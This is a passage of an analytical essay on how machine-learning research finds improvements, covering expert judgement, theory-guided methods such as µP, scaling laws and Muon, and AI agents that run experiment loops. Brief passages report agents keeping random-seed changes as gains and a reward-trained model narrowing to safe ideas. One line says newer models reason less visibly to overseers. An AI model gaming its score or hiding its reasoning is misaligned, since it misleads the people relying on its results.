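But it is the top 5% of a space somebody has already chosen. Suppose there are ten settings, and a less experienced person makes every range twice as wide, adding only bad values. The space becomes $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times larger, and the same chance of success now takes about 61,000 trials, roughly a thousand times as many as with an expert's narrower ranges. Random search therefore supports both sides, since further judgment can add little once the space is narrow, but choosing the space can matter far more.

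The same reasoning may explain why experts do so badly on published ideas. A judge with r = 0.7 picks the better idea in 75% of random pairs. If the pairs are drawn only from the 1% of ideas that this judge finds most promising, accuracy falls to about 58%, because those ideas all look good to the judge and are hard to tell apart. Published methods have passed a similar filter, since their inventors and reviewers had to believe in them first. Experts who score near 50% on such pairs could still be very good at rejecting bad ideas, which is the skill that Jones's economy depends on. The tests don't measure that skill, because they leave out the ideas that every researcher would reject at once.

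### What a choice between two ideas leaves out

These tests may also leave out most of what separates good researchers from average ones. In *TASTE* and in Wen and colleagues' benchmark, somebody else picked the problem and wrote the options. In real research, a person decides what to work on, tries something small, and changes course when the result is surprising. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, define research taste as picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. In their own test, the researcher can respond to results but still doesn't choose the problem.

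The objection is strongest where it concerns feedback. An expert who spends nine minutes on a description can't run a quick check, and a small first experiment may reveal more than another hour of thought. Even in the hundred-hour projects run by Si and colleagues, researchers could adjust datasets, baselines and other details but not the method itself, a rule meant to keep the comparison fair. In ordinary work, many of them would have changed a failing method or dropped it after a week. The low correlation between early ratings and final scores therefore shows that first impressions are unreliable, but it is much weaker evidence about researchers who can act on what they learn.

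The objection is harder to assess for the choice of problem. A good choice could matter more than everything after it, as the choice of search space did in the calculation above, but that doesn't mean people are good at choosing. People learn to predict best when they make many predictions and soon find out whether they were right. A researcher chooses only a few major problems in a career, and the results may take years. Some famous choices would look wise afterwards even if everyone chose at random. No study here measures how well researchers choose problems, so skill at it could be a large advantage, but the evidence doesn't show that anyone reliably has that skill.

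The paired tests are still relevant despite this objection, because a lab with more ideas than computers has to choose between written proposals every week, and the tests are realistic for that decision. On the evidence so far, a quick vote among experts is about as good as a coin toss at choosing between two plausible methods, and a lab might do better to run small versions of both.

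## Cases where understanding shortened the search, and cases where it did not

Experts who can't tell from a written description which idea will win might do better with a theory that predicts it. AI researchers argued publicly about how much they need such theories in December 2017, at NIPS, one of the field's main conferences. In a speech accepting an award he shared with Benjamin Recht for a ten-year-old paper, Ali Rahimi of Google called machine learning alchemy. Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who then directed AI research at Facebook, answered in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that the comparison was insulting and wrong.

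### The alchemy dispute

Rahimi didn't deny that the methods worked. Alchemists discovered metallurgy, glass-making and some medicines, but they also believed they could turn base metals into gold. According to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017), Rahimi worried about building health care and public debate on systems whose makers couldn't explain them. The complaint about research itself is clearest in the two prize-winners' follow-up post, *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), where they regretted that empirical work had come to mean beating benchmarks or "trying things until they work", which is a fair description of grad student descent. They wanted controlled experiments, like those in physics, more than theorems. According to Live Science's *Google AI Expert*, Rahimi and several colleagues proposed specific checks about five months after the talk, such as deleting the parts of a new algorithm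 one at a time to see whether the rest still works.

This argument is weak because the lack of understanding hadn't obviously slowed anyone down. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi granted that alchemical approaches "speed us up" and said the real problem was teaching, because newcomers see entire models working and can't tell what each part does. One of the talk's examples of mysterious fragility also turned out to have an ordinary cause. Training broke after a change in how the software rounded numbers, and a colleague found that the new rounding turned a setting of 0.999 into exactly 1, which made the program divide by zero.

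LeCun replied that inventions nearly always come before their theory. The telescope preceded optics, the steam engine preceded thermodynamics and the airplane preceded aerodynamics, because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only once it matters in practice. He said that insisting on theory had also led the field to abandon neural networks for more than ten years, because nobody could guarantee that their training would converge, although it usually did. He compared this to looking for lost keys under a street light because that's where you can see.

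*Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017) observes that LeCun was partly answering points Rahimi hadn't made, since Rahimi never asked anyone to give up unexplained methods. LeCun's list puts radio before information theory, but James Clerk Maxwell's equations had predicted radio waves about two decades before anyone produced them. Theory can also help after an invention exists. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, use two of LeCun's examples, the steam engine and the airplane, to argue for theory, because aerodynamics later led to better aircraft. A theorist's reply, *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, adds that the lit area is a sensible place to start if you want to map the ground and don't need your keys yet.

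LeCun also doubted that simple theorems about neural networks exist, just as no general formula solves the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern the flow of fluids. But fluid mechanics has been very useful without one. Simon and colleagues give the example of the Reynolds number, which an engineer calculates from a pipe's diameter and the fluid's speed, density and viscosity. The engineer can use it to predict whether the flow will be smooth or turbulent, even though nobody can calculate the turbulent fluid's path. A partial theory of neural networks could save trials in the same way, if it predicted something researchers otherwise have to find by testing.

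### Calculating a learning rate

The learning rate is the best example so far. In a standard network, the best learning rate falls as the layers get wider, so a value tuned on a small model is too high for a large one. Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out the correction by studying what happens to training as the width goes to infinity. Their theory writes the learning rate as

$$\eta = \eta_0 \, n^{c}$$

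where $n$ is the width (the number of units in a layer), $\eta_0$ is a constant that somebody tunes once on a small model, and the theory supplies the exponent $c$. For the weights between inner layers of a network trained with Adam, the optimizer from which AdamW derives, $c$ is −1. If the width doubles, the learning rate halves.

A rough argument shows where the −1 comes from. Each unit multiplies its $n$ inputs by $n$ weights and adds up the results. Adam changes every weight by about $\eta$ at each step, however large or small the gradient is. It also changes them in a coordinated way, so that the $n$ effects add up instead of cancelling. One step therefore changes the unit's output by roughly

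$$\Delta(\text{output}) \approx n \, \eta \times \text{typical input}$$

If the learning rate $\eta$ stays fixed as the network's width $n$ grows, each step has a larger effect, until training breaks down. If $\eta$ falls faster than $1/n$, the inner layers of a very wide network barely change and learn nothing useful. Only $\eta \propto 1/n$ avoids both problems. Yang and Hu called the full set of rules the maximal update parametrization, or µP. It also covers the starting weights and the output layer.

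A student who finds that a learning rate of 0.004 works best with 256 units per layer can calculate that a network with 4,096 units, 16 times as wide, needs 0.00025. In 2022 Yang, Hu and colleagues at Microsoft and OpenAI tested this approach by tuning a model with 40 million weights and transferring its settings to one with 6.7 billion. The larger model beat OpenAI's published results for a GPT-3 model of the same size. The tuning used 7% of the compute of one full training run. Trying 20 settings on the large model would have used nearly 300 times as much compute as the tuning did.

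No lab would have done that, so the saving in practice was smaller. Developers already knew from experience that larger models need lower learning rates. OpenAI had trained its largest GPT-3 model, which was 16 times as wide as the smallest, with a learning rate ten times lower. Developers had therefore found the direction and approximate size of the correction by trial and error, and µP gave them a formula for it.

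The theory clearly came before the result, but later work casts doubt on the theory's explanation of it. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, measured how training changes the signals inside networks of different widths. They found that µP's assumptions hold only briefly at the start of training. After that, weight decay keeps the changes similar across widths, and µP's scaling acts mostly as a warmup, an initial period of low learning rates. A modified warmup schedule could largely replace it. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) also cites evidence that the transfer works mainly early in training and that developers have to adjust the weight decay to extend it. Simon and colleagues accept that a theory of infinitely wide networks doesn't fully account for how well the rule works in finite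 ones.

This matters to anyone who uses µP because transfer works well only with a version of weight decay whose strength doesn't fall along with the learning rate. Kosson and colleagues' explanation gives a reason to expect that, which the original theory did not.

A similar rule for the batch size began as a rule of thumb. Users of SGD found that if they doubled both the batch size and the learning rate, training followed nearly the same path in half as many steps. Theorists later explained this by approximating SGD as a continuous random process, then extended the argument to optimizers such as Adam, for which the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size. Someone who quadruples the batch size should therefore quadruple the learning rate with SGD but only double it with Adam.

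### Scaling laws instead of guesses

Scaling laws guide a larger decision, how to divide a compute budget between a bigger model and more training data. DeepMind's 2022 study, known by the name of its model Chinchilla, fitted the loss of a model with $N$ weights, trained on $D$ tokens, with the formula

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the loss that no model could avoid, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for a model that is too small and the third the penalty for too little data. Training compute $C$ is about $6ND$, so with a fixed budget, more of one means less of the other. The loss is lowest when

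$$N \propto C^{\,\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad D \propto C^{\,\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

DeepMind's fit gave α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, so the exponents are about 0.45 for model size and 0.55 for data. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 2.8 times as large and use about 3.5 times as much data. The 2020 advice from Kaplan's team was to make the model more than five times as large and not quite double the data.

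DeepMind tested its rule by training a model called Chinchilla on about the same compute as its earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text, compared with 280 billion weights and 300 billion tokens for Gopher. The formula gives a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, Chinchilla scored about 67.5% and Gopher scored 60%.

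DeepMind trained more than 400 models to fit the Chinchilla scaling law, but most were far smaller than Gopher. Trying even five model sizes at full scale would have taken five runs as large as Gopher's. Other labs could use the law without repeating the work.

Scaling laws are a kind of understanding without an explanation. Researchers found them by measurement. Simon and colleagues say nobody knows why the loss follows a power law or can reliably calculate the exponents in advance from the data and the network's design. They compare scaling laws to Kepler's laws, which described the planets' orbits decades before Newton explained them.

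Without an explanation, it's hard to notice when a scaling law is wrong. DeepMind's team traced the error in the 2020 scaling law partly to the learning-rate schedule, which Kaplan's team hadn't adjusted to the length of each run. This made the shorter runs look worse than they were and contributed to the conclusion that models should grow faster than their training data. For two years, developers built models, including Gopher, that were too large for their data. A field that relied only on trial and error might have found the mistake sooner, since some lab would probably have trained a smaller model for longer.

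### Muon and the size of a step

The steepest direction is the one that lowers the loss most for a step of a given size, so it depends on how one measures size. Ordinary gradient descent measures it by adding up the squares of the changes to all the weights, as if the weights were one long list. But most of a network's weights form matrices, each of which turns a list of input signals into a list of output signals.

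In 2024 Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, two researchers at MIT, argued that a better measure of a change $\Delta W$ to a matrix is the most it can alter the layer's output, for inputs of a fixed length. Mathematicians call this the spectral norm, $\lVert \Delta W \rVert$. The steepest step then solves

$$\min_{\Delta W} \ \langle G, \Delta W \rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \Delta W \rVert \le \eta$$

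where $G$ is the gradient for that matrix and $\langle G, \Delta W \rangle$ is the expected change in the loss. Any matrix can be written as $G = U \Sigma V^{\top}$, in which $U$ and $V$ describe a set of perpendicular directions and $\Sigma$ lists how strongly the matrix stretches each of them. The solution is

$$\Delta W = -\eta \, U V^{\top}$$

This step keeps the gradient's directions but gives them equal strength. If the gradient has strength 100 in one direction and 1 in another, gradient descent moves the weights 100 times as far in the first, while the new rule moves them equally far in both.

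Keller Jordan and several collaborators built Muon by applying this idea to a running average of recent gradients, and Muon set the speedrun's third record. Jordan still had to experiment. Calculating $U V^{\top}$ exactly is slow, so Muon approximates it with a few rounds of matrix multiplication. Tests showed that strengths anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.3 worked as well as exactly 1, which let Jordan choose a faster approximation. Jordan also kept AdamW for the first and last layers of a language model. The theory supports that choice for the first layer, but Jordan made it for the last layer only because it worked better.

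The theory came before Muon, by several years if one counts Shampoo, a 2018 optimizer that reduces to the same formula when its averaging is switched off. Nobody has counted the trials this saved, but Muon can be compared with Lion, which Google researchers published in 2023 after a program found it by searching through a vast number of candidate formulas. In Wen, Hall and colleagues' re-test of optimizers, Lion performed about as well as AdamW, while Muon was up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on small models. One pair of optimizers can't show that reasoning beats search in general, but here reasoning produced the better optimizer with far less computation.

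The derivation gives the steepest step under the spectral norm, but it doesn't prove that the spectral norm is the right measure. The steepest step also doesn't always lead to the best network. Simon and colleagues list the question of what makes an optimizer good among the field's open problems, and say it remains "fundamentally unclear" why some work better than others.

### Designing with small tasks

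Understanding can also lead to tests that use fewer resources. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. If an article has already mentioned "Dr Okafor", an induction head helps the model predict "Okafor" after the next "Dr".

State space models keep a fixed-size summary of the text instead of looking back at every word. They need less compute than transformers on long texts, but at the time they predicted words less well. Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues suspected that poor recall was the reason, so they wrote artificial tasks that tested only recall. In one, the model had to repeat the symbol that had followed a special marker earlier in a sequence. A transformer scored 100%, while two state space models scored 35.6% and 6.8%. They then designed a new layer, H3, that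 could store a symbol and compare it with later ones. H3 also scored 100%, and on ordinary web text its perplexity was within 0.4 points of the transformer's. A version that kept two attention layers had a perplexity 1.0 points lower than the transformer's.

A later team led by Simran Arora tested the diagnosis on a related family of designs and found that recall of earlier words accounted for 82% of the gap between those designs and transformers. A transformer with 70 million weights recalled more than a rival with 1.4 billion. The result led to another design, Based. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* counts both H3 and Based among the practical successes of studying trained networks. It also includes a 2013 case in which a method for seeing what an image network responds to helped find a record-setting classifier.

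In these cases the analysis came before the design. Nobody reported how many trials it saved, and the main benefit was probably that each trial took little compute. Scoring ideas on the artificial task gives a high correlation $r$ in the earlier formula for choosing ideas, as long as the task tests the ability that holds the design back. It can't reveal other weaknesses. H3 solved the artificial tasks almost perfectly but still fell slightly short of the transformer on real text, and neither design has replaced the transformer.

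### A wrong explanation and a missing one

Batch normalization was Rahimi's main example of alchemy. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced it at Google in 2015. For each unit in a network, it subtracts the average signal across the current batch of examples, divides by the standard deviation, and then lets the network learn a new average and scale. An image network using it reached the same accuracy in one-fourteenth of the training steps. *BatchNorm ten years on* (2025), a set of notes on a later award talk, says the method first cut training from thirty days to fifteen, and then to three because it allowed higher learning rates.

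Ioffe and Szegedy theorized that as a network trains, changes in its early layers keep shifting the distribution of inputs that later layers have to learn from. They called this internal covariate shift and designed batch normalization to reduce it.

In 2018 Shibani Santurkar, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues at MIT tested the theory that batch normalization speeds up training by reducing shifts in the distribution of signals between layers. They added random noise right after each normalization, changing the noise's average and spread at every step. The signals in these networks were less stable than in networks without normalization, yet the networks trained nearly as fast as with ordinary batch normalization. Reducing the shift therefore couldn't be the main reason for the speedup. The team proposed instead that normalization makes the loss change more smoothly as the weights change, which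 makes larger steps safe.

Here the theory came first and led to a method that worked, but the theory was wrong. The method's inventors may have succeeded because it also extended sound older advice, that networks learn faster when their inputs are centred and similarly scaled. A theory that leads to a successful method therefore still needs to be tested separately. The wrong theory could also have narrowed later searches, because someone who believed it would have had no reason to try kinds of normalization that did not keep the distribution of signals steady. The MIT team tried some of these, and they worked about as well.

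Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, took the opposite approach in 2020 and gave no theory at all. A transformer's feed-forward layers normally transform each token's signal, apply an activation function and transform it again. Shazeer replaced the first part with two transformations multiplied together, so that one acts as a gate on the other:

$$\text{output} = \big(f(xW) \odot xV\big)\, W_2$$

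Here $x$ is the input, $W$, $V$ and $W_2$ are matrices of weights, $f$ is an activation function and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Shazeer compared five gated layers, each with a different $f$, with three ordinary layers, and made the gated layers narrower so that all eight needed the same compute. After full training, the gated versions had losses of 1.633 to 1.663, and the ordinary ones 1.677 to 1.683. Shazeer offered no explanation and attributed the success, "as all else, to divine benevolence".

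SwiGLU, one of the five gated versions, later passed Narang and colleagues' audit and became standard. All five beat all three ordinary versions, a much better record than the one in ten typical of published changes. Gating had already helped in the LSTM and in a 2016 language model, so Shazeer was trying a promising idea in a new place. The evidence in the paper suggests that this was research taste, which can save trials without any theory, more than trial and error, though the paper doesn't show how many other ideas failed first.

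| Case | What came first | Trials saved | State of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal update parametrization | Theory | All tuning took 7% of one full run | Seems to hold only early in training |
| Scaling laws | Measurements | Several full-size runs, at the price of 400 smaller ones | Nobody can derive the exponents |
| Muon | Theory | Not counted | Nobody knows why it trains faster |
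| H3 and Based | Analysis of trained transformers | Not counted, but each trial was small | Recall explains most of the gap in related designs |
| Batch normalization | Theory | Not counted | Failed a direct test |
| Gated layers | Trials of eight versions | None | None offered |

In the two cases with a measurable saving, the theory predicted a number, either the learning rate or the size of the model. None of the theories discussed here could rank new designs without training them. This set of cases also favours theory, because people remember the theories that led to something useful. A theory that suggested ten bad optimizers would leave little record, and without those failures nobody can calculate how often ideas based on theory succeed.

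### When parts interact

Economists and management researchers have studied more generally when science helps inventors. Fleming and Sorenson (2004), in *Science as a map in technological search*, treat an invention as a combination of components. They conclude that how much scientific knowledge helps people find a good combination depends on how strongly the components interact.

Suppose a design has ten parts with two options each. If the parts don't interact, a researcher can test any starting design, test a change to each part separately and combine the better options, which takes 11 tests. If every part's effect depends on all the others, there are $2^{10}$ = 1,024 designs, and testing one gives no information about the rest. A researcher who changes one part at a time and keeps improvements will then usually get stuck at a local optimum, a design that no single change improves. Each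 design has a 1/11 chance of being better than all ten designs that differ from it in one part, so about 93 of the 1,024 are local optima, and only one of those is the best overall. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Navigating the Technology Landscape of Innovation* describes the first kind of search as crossing gentle hills and the second as climbing craggy peaks, where an understanding of the underlying science serves as a map.

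Fleming and Sorenson tested this on about 17,000 US patents from 1990. They took later citations of a patent as a sign of its usefulness, and its references to scientific papers as a sign that the inventor had used science. They estimated how strongly a patent's components interact from how readily inventors had combined the same types of component before. Science helped most when the components interacted strongly, and helped little when they were nearly independent. These are correlations, and inventors who cite papers may also have had more money or better training, but that wouldn't easily explain why the advantage depends on how strongly the components interact.

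Fleming and Sorenson suggest that science helps inventors find useful combinations more directly, helps them avoid hopeless ones, and gives them a reason to continue after failures. The last point applies well to neural networks. If Branwen is right that a good idea often fails at first because one setting is slightly wrong, a researcher with a reason to expect success is more likely to check the setting than to drop the idea.

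The choices made in building and training a neural network seem to be fairly strongly coupled. A new optimizer needs its own learning rate, which also depends on the network's width, the batch size and the weight decay. Gundlach and colleagues found that several improvements together gave a much smaller gain than the product of their separate gains. *An Addendum to Alchemy* describes a deeper coupling. Practitioners adjust their network designs until the usual optimizers can train them, so a faster optimizer can do worse on those designs.

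But networks aren't close to the extreme case. If they were, grad student descent would hardly work. The speedrun's contestants improved their record 77 times by building on each other's code, and Patel and Han found that better data and better model recipes helped mostly independently of each other. Fleming and Sorenson's evidence suggests that theory should help less with choosing a data filter than with a new optimizer or design.

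Theory can also reduce the coupling between width and learning rate. A researcher who wants to compare six widths fairly, with eight candidate learning rates for each, needs 48 runs. With µP, the researcher needs only 13: eight at the smallest width to choose the learning rate, and one at each of the other five widths. After that, the researcher can go back to changing one thing at a time. The theory makes trial and error work better, but someone who saw only the remaining trials would not notice the theory's contribution.

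### How far theory has come

Simon and colleagues, a group of 14 theorists, argue that a science of deep learning is emerging, which they call learning mechanics. But they acknowledge that people still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little role in daily practice. They attribute this to complexity, because the weights and gradients all interact, even though researchers can record every one of them during training.

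Some of their examples show how an older theory misled people because its assumptions didn't fit. Near the bottom of a simple bowl-shaped loss with curvature $s$, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the bottom by

$$1 - \eta s$$

If $s$ is greater than $2/\eta$, this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots by more than the last. The textbook advice is therefore to keep the learning rate below $2/s$. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues measured the curvature in real networks, using the whole dataset for every step. The curvature rose during training until it reached about $2/\eta$ and stayed there, while the loss kept falling. The network moves to a region whose curvature suits the learning rate, so someone who measured the curvature at one point and followed the textbook would have ruled out learning rates that work.

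Theorists can now explain why the curvature stops rising there, and work from 2025 predicts the whole path of training for realistic networks in this setting. But they can't yet explain why it rises. The theory also doesn't fully extend to the small random batches and Adam-like optimizers that developers of large models use. Simon and colleagues list ten open problems and expect that a theory of learning can solve them within a decade. Solving two of them, predicting the exponents of scaling laws and designing better optimizers, would directly reduce the number of experiments needed. As theorists, they have an interest in a hopeful forecast, but they name tests that could prove it wrong.

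Other researchers, in a field called mechanistic interpretability, try to break trained networks into parts and explain how those parts produce the networks' behaviour. A full explanation is difficult even for tiny networks. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, trained models with between 8 and 1,408 weights on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest model its researchers more or less fully understand has 32 weights, and despite substantial effort they failed to reach the same understanding of one with 432 (Hilton 2026, *AlgZoo*).

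Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain networks fully. Google DeepMind's did so in 2025, as Smith and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to break networks into understandable components and describe how they interact. Lindsey writes that a complete account has proved difficult, while tools that translate a network's internal activity into text are making progress. The team also wanted work that could help within 6 to 18 months, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down and Anthropic needed to investigate real cases of misbehaviour. The change of plan is therefore only weak evidence that full explanation is impossible.

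Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is more optimistic, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can already understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of weights, and that the field misread the early evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in an old image network made sense, but 99–100% did in a network with ordinary architectural improvements and the same size and training data. Cammarata calls this view a working hypothesis, and explaining single neurons falls short of the full understanding that Hilton's team wants for its 432 weights.

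To choose what to change next, a researcher has to predict how a different design or dataset would affect what the network learns. Knowing what each neuron does would not be enough to predict that. H3 and Based show that even a partial explanation can suggest a good experiment, but their designers still had to train the new models to find out whether they worked.

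## AI agents that run the loop themselves

AI agents can now run the whole loop of grad student descent, from proposing a change to deciding whether to keep it. Software logs every attempt, including the failures that people seldom publish, so we can measure an agent's success rate directly.

### Autoresearch

Karpathy's autoresearch, released in March 2026, is close to the simplest possible version of an agent that runs the loop itself. A person writes the goal and the constraints in an instruction file. According to a post on dev.to, the agent then edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for about five minutes and checks its loss on held-out text. It keeps the edit if the loss fell and reverts it otherwise. It repeats this for days without supervision. The time limit penalises any edit that makes each training step slower.

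In about two days the agent tried roughly 700 edits and kept about 20. As gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) explains, the edits also worked on a model with twice as many layers, where they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11%. The hit rate was therefore 2.9%, or one edit in 35. Since speedups multiply, the average gain from a kept edit was

$$\left(\frac{2.02}{1.80}\right)^{1/20} \approx 1.006$$

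or about 0.6%, compared with 4.6% for the average record in the NanoGPT speedrun.

Some of the 20 edits were probably lucky. By the earlier argument about records, an agent that tests 700 useless edits once each will still beat its previous best about six times. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, note that the kept edits even included changes to the random seed. But luck on the small model wouldn't have carried over to the larger one, so most of the 11% is probably real. Karpathy had already tuned this code by hand and missed these improvements, though he said the agent's work was not yet novel research. In a shorter run, charted on Garry's List, the agent kept 15 of 83 edits, including halving the batch size and raising a learning rate.

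Human researchers fail often too. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, interviewed two of the speedrun's most prolific contributors. One had tried about 30 ideas over three days. Only Paired Head Attention worked, and it made training 3.1% faster. That hit rate is about the same as autoresearch's, but the gain is five times as large. This is a single case, and METR asked about it because it had succeeded, so the contributor's usual hit rate may be lower.

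The loop needs a score that is quick to compute and hard to fool. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, describes a project that used the same pattern to speed up ordinary software. He thinks the project would have been impossible without its 974 existing tests, which could catch edits that broke something.

### When keeping the best version isn't enough

An agent that builds only on its best version can get stuck at a local optimum. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes this happening to an agent that designed an unusual kind of image network over ten weeks and about 100 experiments. Four of the agent's first six ideas worked, then five of the next seven, and then only six of the next 29. Its first success produced 21 of the 27 percentage points it gained in total on CIFAR-10.

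The agent never went back to an earlier design. In a later phase, it repeatedly wrote in its notes that it needed a fundamentally different approach, but it usually then proposed another variation on the current one. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of this caution to the keep-or-revert rule they had imposed.

The first plateau ended when the researchers gave the agent access to research papers and told it that it could make deeper changes to the code. The share of its proposals that changed code rose from 5% to 76%, and accuracy rose from 95.1% to 96.6%. The hit rate barely moved, from 36% to 38%. Because the researchers changed several things at once in a single run, nobody can tell which change helped, but people had to intervene before the agent tried different kinds of ideas.

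Other systems let the agent return to earlier versions. Tree search saves every version it has tested and can branch from any of them. Evolutionary search keeps a population of good versions and modifies or combines them. Google's AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary system, sped up an important piece of Gemini's training code by 23%.

Most of these programs use scores to decide where to branch, but a good idea can score badly because of a bug or a poorly chosen setting. In *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery*, Juneja, Jain and colleagues (2026) give the example of an untuned transformer that scores below an LSTM. A search guided by scores would keep improving the LSTM. In their system, ARTS, a reasoning model reads the code and logs of earlier attempts, infers why each did badly, and picks which to develop.

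ARTS did best on 16 of 22 machine-learning tasks, with an average normalised score 15.3% above that of the leading alternatives. On a language-modelling task, a tree search guided by scores never improved on the starting loss of 4.67, while a simple keep-going loop reached 3.99 and ARTS reached 3.83. Reasoning about failures may explain only part of this advantage, because ARTS also used separate models for choosing ideas and writing code, and deliberately sampled more varied ideas.

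### Learning from hundreds of results

After studying how AI-generated ideas fare when people carry them out, Chenglei Si led a project to automate that work. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) had language models propose ideas in batches, wrote a system to turn each idea into code, and ran the experiments in parallel. After each batch, they gave the model the earlier ideas and their scores. It then generated some new ideas by combining successful ones, and others that were meant to differ from anything tried before.

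They used two tasks. In the post-training task, a small model with 1.5 billion weights learned to solve mathematics problems through reinforcement learning. The pretraining task used code adapted from the NanoGPT speedrun.

| Problem | Starting point | Best result from the search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training (accuracy) | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Pretraining (time to reach the target loss) | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

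On post-training, the search roughly tied with the best student in a Stanford class that had the same assignment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the search's best method in its third batch of 50 ideas. It found that a simpler version of the learning algorithm worked better than the standard one on this task, and then tuned the settings.

In pretraining, the search made only about a fifth of the improvement that people had made, measured on a log scale. It had ten batches of 80 ideas, while the speedrun's contestants had worked for 19 months and could build on each other's records, so the comparison shows how much room for improvement was left, not how quickly each side works.

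More batches didn't always help. Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas throughout, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 soon stopped improving.

On pretraining, GPT-5's ideas for new algorithms did worse on average than its ideas for tuning settings, but one of them was the best overall. The algorithms had an average loss of 3.89, far worse than the starting point of 3.255, while the tuning ideas averaged 3.254. The best algorithm reached 3.170 and the best tuning idea reached 3.195. GPT-5 also proposed more than five times as many algorithms as tuning changes, which gave the algorithms more chances to produce the best result.

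Si and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train an open model, Qwen3-30B, to propose ideas, with each idea's score as the reward. Average accuracy on the post-training problem rose from 25% to 34%, with ideas that failed to run counted as zero, but the best idea in each batch didn't get better.

The cause was a loss of variety. In the pretraining problem, 51 of the first 128 ideas were one of two simple changes, either a different way of rescaling signals or averaging the weights from several points in training. By the end, these made up 119 of 128 ideas. Complicated ideas were more likely to crash and receive no reward, so the model learned to avoid them. Avoiding them helps raise the average reward but makes a discovery less likely.

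A different reward may avoid some of this. In *Learning What to Investigate Next*, Samanta, Efroni and colleagues (2026) trained a model only to choose each investigation, and a separate agent ran the experiments. They rewarded the model when an investigation raised the best score so far, so it got no reward for repeating a successful change within the same project. Training on quick, approximate scores improved results on the final evaluations in all four research environments, including one on neural network design.

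### Whether agents beat blind search

Si and colleagues also compared their search with independent sampling, in which GPT-5 proposed 240 ideas without seeing any results. The two methods did about equally well on the first 80 ideas, but the search that used feedback did better from the second batch onward. GPT-5 was therefore learning something from its trials. Independent sampling still had some direction, because every idea came from a model that had learned from a great deal of machine-learning research.

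*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) compares agents' choices with truly random ones. It analyses 10,469 experiments that two agents, based on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ran over 27 days. The agents designed systems to detect collisions in dashcam videos. Their choices included the network that extracts features from the video, the network that combines those features over time, and the training settings. Li counted 108,000 possible combinations, excluding settings that vary continuously.

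After 50 experiments, the agents' best design had an average precision of 0.985 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.965 for random search. After 100 experiments, the agents were still at 0.985 and random search had reached 0.975, so the gap had halved.

This comparison heavily favours the agents. Li counted their experiments only from the last of four bug fixes. By then the agents had more than 7,000 earlier results to learn from, though bugs had distorted many of them, whereas random search started with none. The scores are also hard to reconcile with Li's statement that the best design of the whole campaign reached 0.9245.

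Li responds to the charge that agents only tune settings by noting that the choice of architecture explained 94% of the variation in scores. That figure measures how much architecture matters for this task, not how well the agents chose it. It falls to 50% in a sample with equal numbers of each design. The most important choice was V-JEPA 2, a network trained on video. The agents spent ten days on networks trained on still images before they tried it, whereas random draws from Li's list of six networks would take about six attempts on average to find it. But random search could find V-JEPA 2 only because it was on the list, and the agents' own search had shown that it belonged there.

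In the last days of the campaign, fixing bugs helped more than any of the agents' ideas. One bug made the program ignore the loss function the agents had selected, and another made it evaluate models on the wrong data. The best score rose from about 0.85 to 0.92 as people fixed the bugs. An agent that searches well can still waste thousands of experiments if the code doesn't run them as specified.

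### Removing the meaning from a problem

An agent could also do well without understanding anything, by treating a design as a list of numbers and searching competently for better ones. Sharan, Chirkov and Abbasloo (2026), in *Do AI Agents Understand Computer Architecture?*, tested this by giving the same agent the same problem in two forms. The agent had to choose 15 settings for a simulated AI chip, such as the size of its memory caches, so that the chip would finish nine calculations as fast as possible within a fixed area.

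In one form, the settings and the simulator's measurements had their real names. In the other, the settings were anonymous variables between 0 and 1, and the measurements had meaningless labels. Both forms had the same possible designs, simulator and amount of information. Half the runs in each form also had a critic, a second copy of the model that reviewed the search after each turn and suggested where to look next.

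| What the agent saw | Critic | Best design of all runs (microseconds) | Average of each run's best | Simulator calls per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real names | No | 709.9 | 718.9 | 58 |
| Real names | Yes | 713.8 | 744.2 | 128 |
| Anonymous variables | Yes | 719.3 | 781.0 | 151 |
| Anonymous variables | No | 750.1 | 819.9 | 194 |

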